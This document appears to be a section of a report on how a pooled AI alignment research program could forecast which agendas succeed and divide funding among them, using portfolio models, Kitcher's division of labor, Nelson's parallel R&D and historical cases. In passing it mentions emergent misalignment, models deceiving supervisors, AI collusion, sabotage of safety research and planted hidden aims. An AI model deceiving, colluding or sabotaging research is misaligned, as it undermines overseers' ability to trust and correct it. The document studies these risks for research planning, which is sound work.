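*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) uses a larger set of 11,488 pairs from public leaderboards. A small model trained on past outcomes picked the winner in 77.1% of test pairs, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 without such training. The test ideas came from the same years as the training ideas, so this was not quite prediction of the future. On 705 pairs from newer benchmarks outside language processing, the best score was 49%. An answer counted only if the model chose the right idea when shown the pair in both orders, so answering at random would score 25%, while guessing once per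 pair and keeping that guess would score 50%. One version did reach 67% on Wen and colleagues' pairs, so some of the skill carries over, but much of it seems to depend on having seen similar comparisons.

AI forecasters are probably getting better. The off-the-shelf models that Wen and colleagues tried in 2025 did no better than chance. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on a somewhat different task, predicting how a proposed change would affect a machine learning system's score. Without special training, Claude Opus 5.5 got the direction right 82% of the time, and its predictions explained about half of the variation in results. All five models in the study underestimated the largest effects, which is a serious weakness for a funder hoping to find rare, large successes.

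The same model also did well when it could choose its own series of experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, found that the model typically matched the best human expert's result with less than half the computing time. They deliberately built tasks with quick feedback and easily checked results.

### Why agendas are harder to forecast

Predicting which alignment agenda will work is harder than predicting which method will win a benchmark contest. In a benchmark contest, everyone knows what counts as winning, both methods run on existing systems, and forecasters can learn from thousands of earlier contests. An agenda may need ten years and has to work on future systems that developers may build quite differently, and forecasters have only a handful of past agendas to compare it with. The ideas in these studies also came mostly from published papers, whereas a funder has to spot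 the research that will never produce anything worth publishing.

Agendas could be easier to judge than individual methods in one respect, because large differences are easier to predict than small ones. Mule and colleagues' trained model was right on 71% of pairs with similar results and about 85% of pairs further apart. Experts who can't separate two similar methods might still recognize that an entire agenda won't work. Grant review panels similarly seem better at rejecting weak proposals than at ranking good ones.

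The few direct tests in alignment are not encouraging. Several concern emergent misalignment, in which training a model on narrowly flawed data makes it misbehave in many unrelated ways. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models could predict when particular training data would cause failures such as deception or flattery. On a scale where guessing gives 50%, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48.8% and Claude Fable 5 scored 51.0%. A purpose-built forecaster reached 69.7% by combining an AI's reading of the data with the model's behavior before training and how often each failure had occurred in earlier experiments. A record of comparable cases seems to help a good deal, but nobody has such a record for research agendas.

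Human researchers may do no better. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), three or four researchers predicted the main results of each of six AI safety experiments. Their predictions were poor, even though each group included the person running the experiment. Six experiments are too few to be conclusive, but the results of a single experiment should be easier to predict than whether a whole agenda will work.

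Scoring a forecast also requires agreement about what happened, and alignment has no agreed measure of success. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that rates of emergent misalignment shift substantially when researchers score identical outputs with a different AI judge or cutoff. Chen and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they used their forecaster to remove suspect examples from training data. The resulting models usually looked safer on multiple-choice questions but showed little advantage in open-ended conversations, so whether the filtering worked depends on which result counts.

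The problem is much worse for whole agendas. Suppose a program funds interpretability for ten years and no disaster happens. The research may have prevented one, or the danger may never have existed. Unless the program decides beforehand what would count as success, its experts can probably all claim afterwards that they were right.

### Why experts disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from a few beliefs about AI, and one of the most important is how hard alignment will be. As the review by Arb Research showed, some agendas aim at an average case and others at the worst. A made-up example shows how much this can matter. Two reviewers agree that an evaluation agenda has a 30% chance of making AI safe if alignment is fairly easy, and 2% if it is hard. They also agree that a verifiable architecture has a 5% chance in the easy case and 10% in the hard one. The first reviewer puts the probability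 of the easy case at 80%, which gives

- evaluation: 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 2% ≈ 24%
- verifiable architecture: 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 10% = 6%

The second reviewer puts it at 20%, which gives

- evaluation: 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 2% ≈ 8%
- verifiable architecture: 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 10% = 9%

Researchers who disagree about how hard alignment is can rank the agendas in opposite orders, even if they agree about how each would perform if alignment were easy or hard. This may be why ratings of verifiable architectures were so polarized in O'Brien and colleagues' survey, although the survey did not ask people how hard they thought alignment was.

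Views about timing have a similar effect. The summit guests gave the year by which they saw a 50% chance of AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy. Those who said 2032 or earlier leaned towards spending more on the problem of misaligned AI, while those who gave later dates leaned clearly towards spending less. Almost three quarters of the group gave a date of 2035 or earlier. If they are right, an agenda that starts now and needs ten years is likely to finish too late, unless AI speeds up the research or governments slow down AI. Someone who expects such AI in 2045, the latest date anyone gave, has much less reason to worry about this.

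Researchers also disagree about whether results on today's models will carry over to later ones, and it is hard to tell whether they carry over even between existing models. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* describes emergent misalignment as robust across model families and sizes, citing two papers from 2025. But *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a replication attempt by Schreiber and Goldstein, who found the effect consistently in only 2 of 12 open-weight models (which anyone can download), mainly at the largest sizes. If the effect grows with size, experiments on small models understate the danger, but if it depends on quirks of particular models, those experiments may reveal little about future ones.

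Researchers also disagree about what such results mean. *Position* (2026), a critique of this line of research, trained a model on harmless data about aesthetic preferences, and an AI judge classified 5.9% of the model's coherent answers as misaligned. Others had reported about 4% after training on deliberately harmful code. Harmless training may be riskier than people assumed, or the test may be picking up something other than misalignment. The two readings imply very different levels of spending on the problem.

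Values cause some disagreements too. Saeri and colleagues separate factual questions, such as who is exposed to a risk, from questions about who should be responsible for it. More data can't answer the second kind. Choosing between agendas involves both. Two funders with identical forecasts might divide their money differently because one gives more weight to preventing extinction and the other to preventing smaller, more likely harms.

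### Disagreements that experiments could settle soon

Whether results carry over between models is the easiest of these questions to test. A program could probably do it within months by repeating the same experiment on increasingly capable models, with the judge, the cutoff and a harmless comparison dataset fixed in advance. In a similar test, Chen and colleagues built their forecaster with results from 12 weaker models and tried it on 5 stronger ones. It beat chance, so some patterns hold as models improve. But such experiments can't rule out a sudden change at a level of ability that no model has reached, such as models becoming able to recognize every test.

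Experiments could also test some of the assumptions behind agendas. Debate depends on ordinary training finding the models' best strategies, and researchers can look for cases where it doesn't. For interpretability, one team could train a hidden aim into a model, a second could try to find it from the model's internals, and a third could try simpler methods for comparison. Experts seem fairly keen on studying deliberately flawed models of this kind. The fourteen who rated the area in O'Brien and colleagues' survey gave it averages of 4.07 for importance and 3.86 for tractability. A clear failure in such a test should lower everyone's estimate of an agenda, but a success would be weaker evidence because a planted aim may be easier to find than one that developed by itself.

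Experiments on current models will do much less to settle how hard it will be to align systems more capable than people, or when such systems will arrive. A program will have to divide its first budget while its experts still disagree about both.

The program could, however, test with fairly little effort whether those experts can forecast at all. Before each experiment, researchers inside and outside the team would write down the result they expected, and the program would score their predictions afterwards. Distinguishing 60% accuracy from chance takes roughly 200 independent yes-or-no questions. The Alignment Project's 60 funded projects could supply that many with three or four questions each, though questions about the same project would not be fully independent. A record no better than chance would be a strong reason to distrust the experts' rankings of agendas, though a good record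 on experiments would not prove that they can judge whole agendas.

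## How widely should the effort be spread?

Since experts have little proven ability to pick the agenda that will work, a pooled program might prefer to back several and see which succeeds. But every agenda it adds takes money from the others, and at some point each has too little to achieve anything. That point depends mostly on how quickly returns diminish and on whether the agendas would all fail for the same reasons.

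### The goal as a formula

Let *xᵢ* be what the program spends on agenda *i*, and *pᵢ*(*xᵢ*) the probability that the agenda then produces a way to make advanced AI safe. Suppose that one working agenda is enough, and that each succeeds or fails independently of the others. The program fails only if every agenda fails. With a budget *B*, it should therefore choose its spending to maximize

*P* = 1 − ∏(1 − *pᵢ*(*xᵢ*)), where ∑*xᵢ* = *B*

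An agenda's marginal return, measured in *P*, equals the increase in its own chance of success from one more unit of spending, multiplied by the probability that all the other agendas fail. If interpretability has a higher marginal return than debate, the program can raise *P* by moving a unit from debate to interpretability. At the best division no such move helps, so marginal returns are equal. Writing *pᵢ*′ for the rate at which *pᵢ* rises with spending, this means that

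*pᵢ*′(*xᵢ*) / (1 − *pᵢ*(*xᵢ*))

is the same for every agenda that gets money, and no higher for any agenda that gets none. The rule works when returns diminish from the first unit onwards.

Much of this reasoning comes from philosophy of science. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagined a group of chemists who want to know the structure of a molecule and can choose between two methods. Each chemist sensibly picks the more promising method, so nobody tries the other, and if the popular method happens to be a dead end they never find the answer. Kitcher gave each method a success probability of π(1 − e^(−*kn*)), where *n* is the number of people using it, *k* is how quickly it responds to effort, and π is its chance of success with unlimited effort. If the two methods can't both succeed, the best number of people to put on the more promising one, out of *N*, is

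*n* = (*kN* + ln π₁ − ln π₂) / 2*k*

The less promising method should get some people as long as π₁/π₂ is below e^(*kN*). When *kN* is 3, that limit is about 20, so even a method one-tenth as promising as its rival should get some.

Kitcher also showed that self-interest can partly replace a planner. If the chemists are competing for a prize, a crowded method becomes less attractive because more people would share the credit, and they end up divided roughly in proportion to the methods' prospects. This can fail when a method needs many people to get started, since nobody gains by being the first to switch. A laboratory director can solve that problem by moving a whole group at once, and a pooled program could do the same for an alignment agenda that no researcher would risk joining alone.

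Philosophers still argue about how general these results are. In *Epistemic landscapes, optimal search and the division of cognitive labor*, Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015) concluded that a well-known later model by Weisberg and Muldoon had not shown any epistemic reason to divide labor, and that deliberately seeking out new approaches need not be the best strategy. So diversity isn't valuable in itself, and the case for it depends on how returns change as effort is added.

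### A worked example

A hypothetical program can divide 12 research teams among three agendas. On Kitcher's curve, the chance that an agenda succeeds with *x* teams is *p* = π(1 − e^(−*x*/4)), where π is the chance that its basic idea is sound. For the three agendas, π is 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. The factor in parentheses is the chance that *x* teams are enough to make a sound idea work, which is 63% for four teams and 95% for twelve.

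The table gives the probability that at least one agenda succeeds. In the "nested" column, the 0.3 agenda can be sound only if the 0.4 agenda is, and the 0.2 agenda only if the 0.3 agenda is. In the last column, the agendas are independent again, but any agenda with fewer than six teams achieves nothing.

| Teams on the 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 agendas | Independent | Nested | Independent, with a minimum of six teams |
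|---|---|---|---|
| 12-0-0 | 38.0% | 38.0% | 38.0% |
| 6-6-0 | 47.1% | 36.3% | 47.1% |
| 4-4-4 | 47.1% | 34.0% | 0% |
| 6-4-2 | 48.5% | 36.0% | 31.1% |

When the agendas are independent, splitting the money equally gives a chance of success 9.1 percentage points higher than putting everything on the best agenda. The 6-4-2 split, which is nearly optimal, adds only another 1.4 points, so most of the gain comes from spreading the money rather than from ranking the agendas well. Even a program that ranked the agendas backwards and chose 2-4-6 would have a 42.3% chance of success, which is better than funding only the best agenda. Adding a third agenda matters much less than adding a second, since an equal split between the best two does as well as an equal split among all three.

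This is reassuring for a program whose experts can't rank agendas reliably, but it holds only because the three agendas have fairly similar prospects. If π were 0.6, 0.05 and 0.05, concentrating the effort would give 57.0% and splitting it equally would give 41.8%. Ranking matters when one agenda is far better than the rest, which is also when experts are most likely to recognize the gap.

The program also has to count what other funders spend. Suppose AI companies have already put 12 teams on the 0.4 agenda, and the program has 12 more to assign. Adding them to the same agenda would raise the overall chance of success from 38.0% to 39.9%. Putting seven on the 0.3 agenda and five on the 0.2 agenda instead would raise it to 60.0%. In this case the program should give nothing to the most promising agenda. The same may be true of iterative alignment, which already has 500 or more full-time staff.

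Investment theory applies only partly to a portfolio of research agendas. An investor receives the sum of the returns and diversifies to make that sum less variable. When one working agenda is enough, a second success adds little, and an alignment program has no reason to want low variance. Its result is either success or failure, with a variance of *P*(1 − *P*). That variance is 0.236 if everything goes on one agenda and 0.250 for the 6-4-2 split, so minimizing it would favor the single agenda, which is the worse plan. Funding nothing would reduce the variance to zero, because failure would be certain. Spending also changes an agenda's chances, whereas buying a few shares does not make a company more profitable. As in finance, though, the value of diversification depends on correlation.

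The goal changes if safety requires more than one agenda to succeed. If it requires at least two of the three, concentration can't work, the equal split has a 9.2% chance of success, and the 6-4-2 split has an 8.9% chance. If all three must succeed, the program should maximize the product of their probabilities. The best division is then exactly equal, whatever the values of π, because the weakest agenda is as necessary as the strongest. The argument for spreading the money gets stronger as safety requires more agendas to succeed, but the chance of success under any plan falls.

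### Agendas that fail together

The nested column shows how much the benefit of spreading depends on independence. In that column, there is a 20% chance that all three ideas are sound, a 10% chance that only the best two are, a 10% chance that only the best one is, and a 60% chance that none is. Whenever a team on another agenda could succeed, a team on the 0.4 agenda could too, so moving people away from it never helps. Concentration therefore does better than an equal split, at 38.0% against 34.0%.

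However, a program would need to be fairly sure of this. If it thinks the agendas could be either nested or independent, 12-0-0 beats 6-4-2 only when the probability that they are nested is above about 84%. Real agendas probably fall between the two. For instance, several might depend on models not deceiving their supervisors, while each has further assumptions of its own.

Even AI systems built by different companies can be far from independent in their mistakes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reports an experiment by Nogueira and colleagues, who had twelve AI models write programs for 224 problems. Programs from different models failed the same tests far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A majority vote among five programs gave less than half the reliability gain that five independent programs would have given. The experiment concerned software rather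 than alignment, but it is a reason to worry about safety methods that rely on one AI model to catch another's mistakes.

A program can reduce the overlap by choosing agendas that rest on different assumptions. The Future of Life Institute's *Portfolio approach to AI safety research* (2017) defended the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's controversial work on the grounds that it relied on a combination of assumptions nobody else was exploring. Following this advice requires knowing which assumptions the agendas share.

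Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, made the first dedicated attempt to find out. They considered defense in depth, in which developers use several protections so that one can fail without disaster. If their failures were independent, ten protections that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together only once in ten billion times. If they always failed together, the risk would still be 10%, and a single protection with a 1% failure rate would be safer than all ten.

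They examined seven techniques. Three of them, debate, Scientist AI and representation engineering, belong to agendas described earlier. Representation engineering is a form of interpretability in which researchers find the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken them. The other four are:

- reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that human raters prefer;
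- reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which another AI does the rating according to written principles;
- weak-to-strong generalization, in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model in the hope that it will outperform its teacher;
- iterated amplification, in which a person breaks a hard task into pieces for weaker AIs, trains a better AI on the results, and repeats the process.

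Dung and Mai asked whether each technique had a non-negligible chance of failing under each of seven conditions, with "yes" meaning that the technique is vulnerable to that condition. The first condition is that developers won't accept the technique's "safety tax", meaning the money or performance they give up by using it. The others are that AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps, that models learn to deceive early in training, that AI systems collude, that emergent misalignment occurs, that checking an answer is not much easier than producing one, and that models generalize from their safety training in dangerous ways.

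| Technique | Safety tax | Capability jumps | Early deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Hard checking | Bad generalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| RLAIF | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Weak-to-strong | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Debate | unclear | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Representation engineering | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
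| Scientist AI | yes | unclear | no | unclear | no | no | no |
| Iterated amplification | yes | no | no | no | no | no | yes |

The techniques that need few extra resources and fit easily into current training (RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalization) share five weaknesses, so using all three adds little protection. Six of the seven techniques Dung and Mai examine are vulnerable to bad generalization, so they consider it one of the most pressing research problems. They also argue that a technique that fails in different conditions from the others often deserves priority over a more reliable one that fails in the same conditions as the others.

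They consider Scientist AI and iterated amplification promising because these have few weaknesses apart from their cost. Companies in a race are unlikely to pay it, but a publicly funded program might. They find Scientist AI the more tractable of the two because it does not need a person to break down every task. They also recommend research on combining debate with representation engineering, because each covers most of the other's weaknesses. They think AI companies are best placed to do this research.

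These ratings are Dung and Mai's judgments, which they call highly exploratory, and some don't match their text. There they treat capability jumps as a definite weakness of Scientist AI and say that iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion. If the ratings are changed to match, iterated amplification has four weaknesses, twice as many as representation engineering. They also write that, of the weaknesses representation engineering might cover for debate, it is vulnerable only to early deception. But their analysis makes bad generalization a key weakness of representation engineering too, so pairing it with debate would leave that problem unsolved. Debate's apparent resistance to deception rests partly on formal results about ideal play, which ordinary training may not reach.

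A yes-or-no rating also doesn't show how likely each weakness is. Two techniques that share one likely weakness may be a worse combination than two that share three unlikely ones. And the study leaves out safety evaluations and the monitoring and control of models that might be misaligned.

Some of the techniques may be impossible to combine. RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong generalization and representation engineering all work with today's training methods. Debate and iterated amplification assume that a model acquires its abilities and its alignment in the same process, and Scientist AI requires a new AI design. The techniques with the most different failure modes are therefore the hardest to combine, which is a serious problem for defense in depth.

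Difficulty combining agendas is less serious for a research program that needs only one of them to work, because alternatives don't have to run in the same system. Scientist AI and representation engineering are the only pair with no shared or possibly shared weakness in Dung and Mai's ratings. They may be difficult to combine, but they make a good pair of separate bets. Dung and Mai similarly suggest keeping some methods in reserve in case conditions change.

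### The case for concentration

The best argument for backing only one or two agendas is that alignment research may produce most of its benefit late. A method that detects half of all hidden aims might provide very little safety, and almost all of its value might come from the final improvements. Kitcher considered this possibility with a second curve, on which returns grow slowly at first, speed up once enough people have joined, and then level off. If fully developing the better method would take the whole workforce or more, everyone should work on it. If less than half the workforce could fully develop either method, the planner should divide people between them.

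The last column of the worked example shows a simple version of this problem. When an agenda needs at least six teams to succeed, an equal split achieves nothing, and a 6-4-2 split wastes half the teams. The best plan is 6-6-0, with a 47.1% chance of success. The program should put everything on a single agenda only when the minimum exceeds six teams.

Minimum sizes probably differ between agendas. *The relationship between quality and quantity in research* (Europhysics News, 2010) describes a model that Kenna and Berche fitted to research evaluations in Britain and France. They estimated the lower critical mass, roughly the size a group needs to be viable, at about 2 people in pure mathematics, 6 in applied mathematics, 10 in biology and 13 in physics. Quality rose more slowly with size once a group reached twice that number, perhaps because people can no longer keep up with all their colleagues.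 Alignment was not one of the fields, but if learning theory and formal verification resemble mathematics, a few people could keep them viable, while interpretability may need a group closer in size to those in experimental science. If the minimums in the example were six, four and two teams instead of six for all, the 6-4-2 split would lose nothing.

Studies of grant size give only limited support for concentrating funds. *Concentration or dispersal of research funding?* (Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen, 2019) reviewed 92 papers, including 19 studies of how grant size relates to scientific output. In 17 of the 19, larger grants did not increase output, reduced it, or brought diminishing returns above some threshold. The other two found benefits but did not look for a threshold. The thresholds varied widely. In one group of NIH grants, output per laboratory fell once funding passed about $750,000,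 while in another, returns began to diminish only at about $4.5 million. Aagaard and colleagues conclude that grants can be too small as well as too large.

Most of these studies measured publications and citations, often in biomedicine, and compared individual researchers and groups rather than whole fields. They are a good reason not to give one laboratory too much money, but they don't show that an agenda with ten laboratories would do better with five. A program could still concentrate on two agendas while funding many groups within each.

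A shortage of senior researchers may limit a program more than a lack of money. MATS Research, which trains people for AI safety work, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. Even when they had funding, many organizations could not take on more junior researchers because they lacked senior people to supervise them. Supervision got worse when anyone supervised too many. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, which draws on about three years of posts and documents about hiring, reports the same shortage. The MATS findings are impressions from interviews rather than measurements, but they suggest that a program with money for eight agendas might find leaders for only three or four.

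The shortage of leaders is a better argument against starting agendas from nothing than against supporting several that already have leaders. *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, a reply to Kitcher, points out that moving scientists from one method to another is difficult in practice, and stresses training and recruitment instead. An expert in formal verification, for example, might make a mediocre interpretability researcher. If senior people can't easily switch, closing their agendas to gather them on a single one would waste their knowledge.

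Compute creates a similar tension. Juijn and colleagues argue that Europe's public effort would need about 200,000 of Nvidia's advanced "superchips", in no more than five campuses, because chips must exchange data quickly during large training runs. Spreading the chips across every participating country would waste much of their value. They accept that running several agendas in parallel takes more compute than pursuing one. Researchers can share hardware in one place while working on different ideas, but a program with only enough chips for one large experiment at a time would have to make some agendas wait.

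Short timelines strengthen the case for concentration. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites forecasts that put the median time from AI that can automate coding to AI that outperforms the best human experts at 9 to 18 months. A program with less time can do less work, as if it had a smaller budget, and a smaller budget should be spread less widely. In the example with independent agendas, all the money should go to the 0.4 agenda if the budget is below about 1.8 units, and the 0.2 agenda should get nothing until the budget reaches about 6. Halving the time available would therefore reduce the best number of agendas from three to two. A very short deadline would leave only one, probably whichever could produce something usable soonest.

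These arguments are strong against a long list of tiny grants but weaker against two or three properly staffed agendas. To justify funding only one agenda, the program would need good evidence that that agenda was far more promising than the others, that the others would succeed only if it did, or that spending less than the entire budget on it would be useless.

### Research that also speeds up AI

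The formula so far assumes that spending on one agenda never harms the others. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, argue that realistic work can advance alignment as one group understands it but be counterproductive as another group does. A more widely recognized harm is that some alignment research also makes AI more capable. RLHF, for example, made models not only less likely to cause offense but also easier to use.

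*Against racing to AGI* (2025) explains why faster AI progress hurts every agenda. If AI advances twice as fast, developers replace each generation of models in half the time, so researchers have half as long to use it for safety work. In the example, losing a tenth of the available effort would lower the best achievable chance of success from 48.5% to about 46.4%. An agenda that causes such a loss may still be worth funding, but the program should subtract the loss from the agenda's benefits.

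Let *cᵢ* be how much each unit spent on agenda *i* lowers the overall chance of success by speeding up AI. The program should then maximize *P* − ∑*cᵢxᵢ*, which means equalizing marginal returns after subtracting *cᵢ*. Suppose each team on the 0.4 agenda lowers the chance of success by one percentage point in this way, and teams on the other agendas don't lower it at all. The 6-4-2 split then gives a 42.5% chance and 4-5-3 gives 43.5%, so the most promising agenda should no longer get the most teams. The chance falls most, from 38.0% to 26.0%, if all twelve teams work on that agenda.

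It is difficult to estimate how much alignment research also advances AI capabilities. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) argues that foundations, governments and AI companies currently fund alignment without any shared measure of this effect, and that no available method can eliminate it entirely. Interpretability has no accepted test of whether a result helps safety more than capability, and work on detecting ways around a model's safety rules can help people find new ways around them. One respondent to O'Brien and colleagues' survey worried that even work in its top-ranked area, forecasting new abilities, could enable advances that offset the safety benefits.

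A better score on a safety benchmark may not represent progress on safety separate from general capability. *Safetywashing* (2024) tested whether scores on popular safety benchmarks rise with a model's general ability and training compute. A high correlation suggests that a benchmark largely measures capability, though a low correlation does not guarantee that the benchmark is good. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), a later audit of four benchmarks for AI agents, found that a combined measure of capability tracked success at tasks but did not consistently track either of two safety outcomes. A program should therefore check each benchmark before using it to compare agendas.

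Gan's model suggests that the effort could be worthwhile. A regulator in the model must set the shares of an AI company's compute that go to safety research, capability research and customers before knowing how safety research works. Gan tried 13 possibilities for how it works. In the ten where safety work did not advance capability, the regulator's choice led to a catastrophe risk at most 0.28 percentage points higher than the best choice on the same grid of options. When safety work might advance capability, the largest loss was 5.9 points in one main case. Knowing in advance whether it would do so removed that loss, but knowing whether safety research was unproductive did not reduce it.

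Those figures come from an artificial scenario and assume that the regulator can learn the answer perfectly and for free. The spillover is partly helpful in Gan's model because it reduces the delay and lost services that extra safety work would otherwise cause, whereas a program worried about speed would count it as a harm. But in both cases, not knowing the size of the spillover can lead to the wrong division of resources.

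A program could estimate a range for the leakage from each agenda and check whether any value in that range would change its decision. In the example, 6-4-2 remains better than 4-5-3 as long as leakage from each team on the 0.4 agenda subtracts less than about half a percentage point. If every plausible estimate is below that, the program can fund the agenda without measuring the leakage more precisely.

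## How have large programs fared with one approach or several?

While studying how the US Air Force developed aircraft, RAND Corporation economist Richard Nelson worked out when to pursue several approaches in parallel. *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959) recommends this when the technical advance is large, nobody knows which design is best, and a prototype costs little compared with the finished system. Running several approaches is then cheap at the start, when each yields a lot of information, and expensive later.

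### Nelson's fighter plane

*Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) works through the example in the 1961 version of Nelson's paper. The Air Force wants a new fighter and has several possible designs, each with a 40% chance of being good. Building and flying a prototype costs $10 million, takes 20 months, and shows whether the design is good or poor. A good design then needs another $50 million and 20 months to finish, while a poor one needs $100 million and 50 months. The Air Force can build several prototypes at once, but it finishes only one plane, choosing a good design if it has found one.

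With *n* prototypes, the chance that every design is poor is 0.6ⁿ. The expected cost in millions of dollars and the expected time in months are therefore

cost = 10*n* + 50 + 50 × 0.6ⁿ

time = 40 + 30 × 0.6ⁿ

| Prototypes | Expected cost | Expected time | Cost if each month also costs $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $90.0 million | 58.0 months | $148.0 million |
| 2 | $88.0 million | 50.8 months | $138.8 million |
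| 3 | $90.8 million | 46.5 months | $137.3 million |
| 4 | $96.5 million | 43.9 months | $140.4 million |
| 5 | $103.9 million | 42.3 months | $146.2 million |

A second prototype costs $10 million but lowers the expected cost of finishing the plane by $12 million, so building two is cheaper and faster than building one. A third costs more than it saves, but Nelson assumed that each month of delay cost the Air Force $1 million, and including that cost makes three the best number.

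Duplicating the later stage is much less attractive. Finishing two planes regardless of the test results would cost $180 million on average, and the first would be ready no sooner than if the Air Force had built two prototypes and finished only the better one.

The gain also depends on the test's accuracy. If a test flight classified designs correctly only 90% of the time, the second prototype would no longer pay for itself in money alone. Even if each month of delay is counted as a $1 million cost, the test would have to be right about 76% of the time for the second prototype to be worth building. If the test were no better than a coin toss, the $10 million spent on the second prototype would be wasted.

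Scherer objects that Nelson left out trying designs one after another. If the Air Force builds a second prototype only when the first is poor, and a third only when the second is poor, the expected cost falls to $80.4 million, less than for any of the parallel plans, but the plane takes 65.7 months. This plan is better than building two prototypes in parallel only if a month's delay costs less than about $510,000. Trying approaches in sequence becomes more attractive when developers learn something from each attempt that is useful for the next.

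An alignment program with plenty of time could also fund one agenda and move on if it failed, but a short deadline makes that too risky.

### The Manhattan Project

Nelson's own example of parallel research was the American effort to build an atomic bomb. When it began, physicists knew that splitting uranium atoms released energy, but nobody produced a self-sustaining chain reaction until December 1942. Lenfle (2011), in *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty*, describes how little information the leaders had for planning. In October 1942 General Leslie Groves, the project's new director, asked scientists how accurately they could estimate the amount of material a bomb would need. They said to within a factor of ten, so an estimate of 100 pounds could mean anywhere from 10 to 1,000.

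Two materials, uranium-235 and plutonium, might work in a bomb. Uranium-235 makes up less than 1% of natural uranium and is extremely hard to separate from the rest. Plutonium is easier to separate, but the project would have to make it in reactors, and almost nothing was known about it. In May 1942 the project had five ways of producing one or the other, and Scherer puts the expected cost of each at about $100 million. James Conant, one of the leaders, wanted to continue with all five because they looked equally promising and dropping any of them might mean "betting on the slower horse unconsciously".

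Conant was right to distrust the rankings of the methods, because according to Scherer the order changed several times between 1940 and 1943. In December 1941, separating uranium in centrifuges was one of the two favorites, but by November 1942 it had proved unworkable and the project had canceled the centrifuge plant.

The Los Alamos laboratory divided its work on the bomb itself in a similar way. Most of the effort went into a gun that would fire one piece of plutonium or uranium into another. As a backup, a small group worked on implosion, in which explosives squeeze a core of plutonium. A still smaller group studied a fusion bomb, which nobody expected to be ready during the war.

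In April 1944 the laboratory received its first reactor-made plutonium. Its atoms split spontaneously five times as often as those in earlier samples made in a particle accelerator. By July it was clear that a plutonium gun would never work, which left the project with no bomb that could use its plutonium. It did have a bomb design that could use uranium, but the uranium plants were far behind schedule and there was hardly any enriched uranium.

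The laboratory's director, Robert Oppenheimer, reorganized it around implosion in two weeks. The project's leaders also revived thermal diffusion, a uranium enrichment method they had rejected at the start, and stopped treating the enrichment methods as competitors. Thermal diffusion enriched the uranium slightly, gaseous diffusion enriched it further, and the electromagnetic plant completed the enrichment. The project tested an implosion bomb on July 16, 1945. The United States dropped a uranium gun bomb on Hiroshima on August 6 and a plutonium implosion bomb on Nagasaki on August 9.

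Lenfle concludes that a parallel program should expect to combine approaches and add new ones along the way, whereas in Nelson's model the program only picks a winner. The case also shows the value of a small backup. The implosion group had been working for about a year when the favored design failed, and starting from nothing in July 1944 would have delayed the project by about a year.

Few programs would have the resources to copy the Manhattan Project. Well over 600,000 people worked on it, according to the National Park Service's *Science & Engineering of the Manhattan Project*. Its leaders accepted that scale because they feared that Germany would get the bomb first. That fear was mistaken. According to the US Department of Energy's history of the project, the Germans were little nearer to a bomb at the end of the war than at the beginning.

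### Operation Warp Speed

The US government announced Operation Warp Speed, its COVID-19 vaccine program, on May 15, 2020. Its leaders knew much more than Groves had, because scientists had already studied a closely related coronavirus and spent years on the vaccine technologies. General Gustave Perna, the program's chief operating officer, told the US Senate that the plan was to back two candidates in each of four technologies, so that one company or one technology could fail without ending the program (Perna, 2021, *Federal Coronavirus 2019 Response*). Each candidate needed promising early data, a quick route into large trials, and a developer that could make more than 100 million doses by mid-2021.

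The program ended up with six candidates that used three technologies. The table shows their status on March 1, 2021, with figures from the Congressional Research Service's *Operation Warp Speed Contracts for COVID-19 Vaccines and Ancillary Vaccination Materials* (2021).

| Developer | Technology | Federal contracts | US status | Preliminary effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer/BioNTech | mRNA | $5.97 billion | authorized | 95% |
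| Moderna | mRNA | $5.89 billion | authorized | 94.5% |
| Johnson & Johnson | viral vector | $1.46 billion | authorized | 72% |
| AstraZeneca/Oxford | viral vector | $1.20 billion | in late trials | 70% |
| Novavax | protein | $1.60 billion | in late trials | 95.6% |
| Sanofi/GSK | protein | $2.07 billion | in early trials | none yet |

These contracts total about $18.2 billion, of which $4.9 billion was for vaccines without US authorization at that point. The totals include extra doses that the government ordered after a vaccine had been shown to work, so they don't show how the government divided its money among the candidates at the start. An early failure can cost little. A seventh candidate, from Merck and the nonprofit IAVI, received $38 million from a federal agency outside Warp Speed, and its developers dropped it in January 2021 because it didn't work well enough.

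Ranking the vaccine technologies by track record would have been a mistake. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a report by the US government's auditors, describes the protein technology as the only one of the three with a proven record. The other two had never been used in a licensed vaccine. Yet both mRNA vaccines received authorization in December 2020, and neither protein vaccine had received it by the following March.

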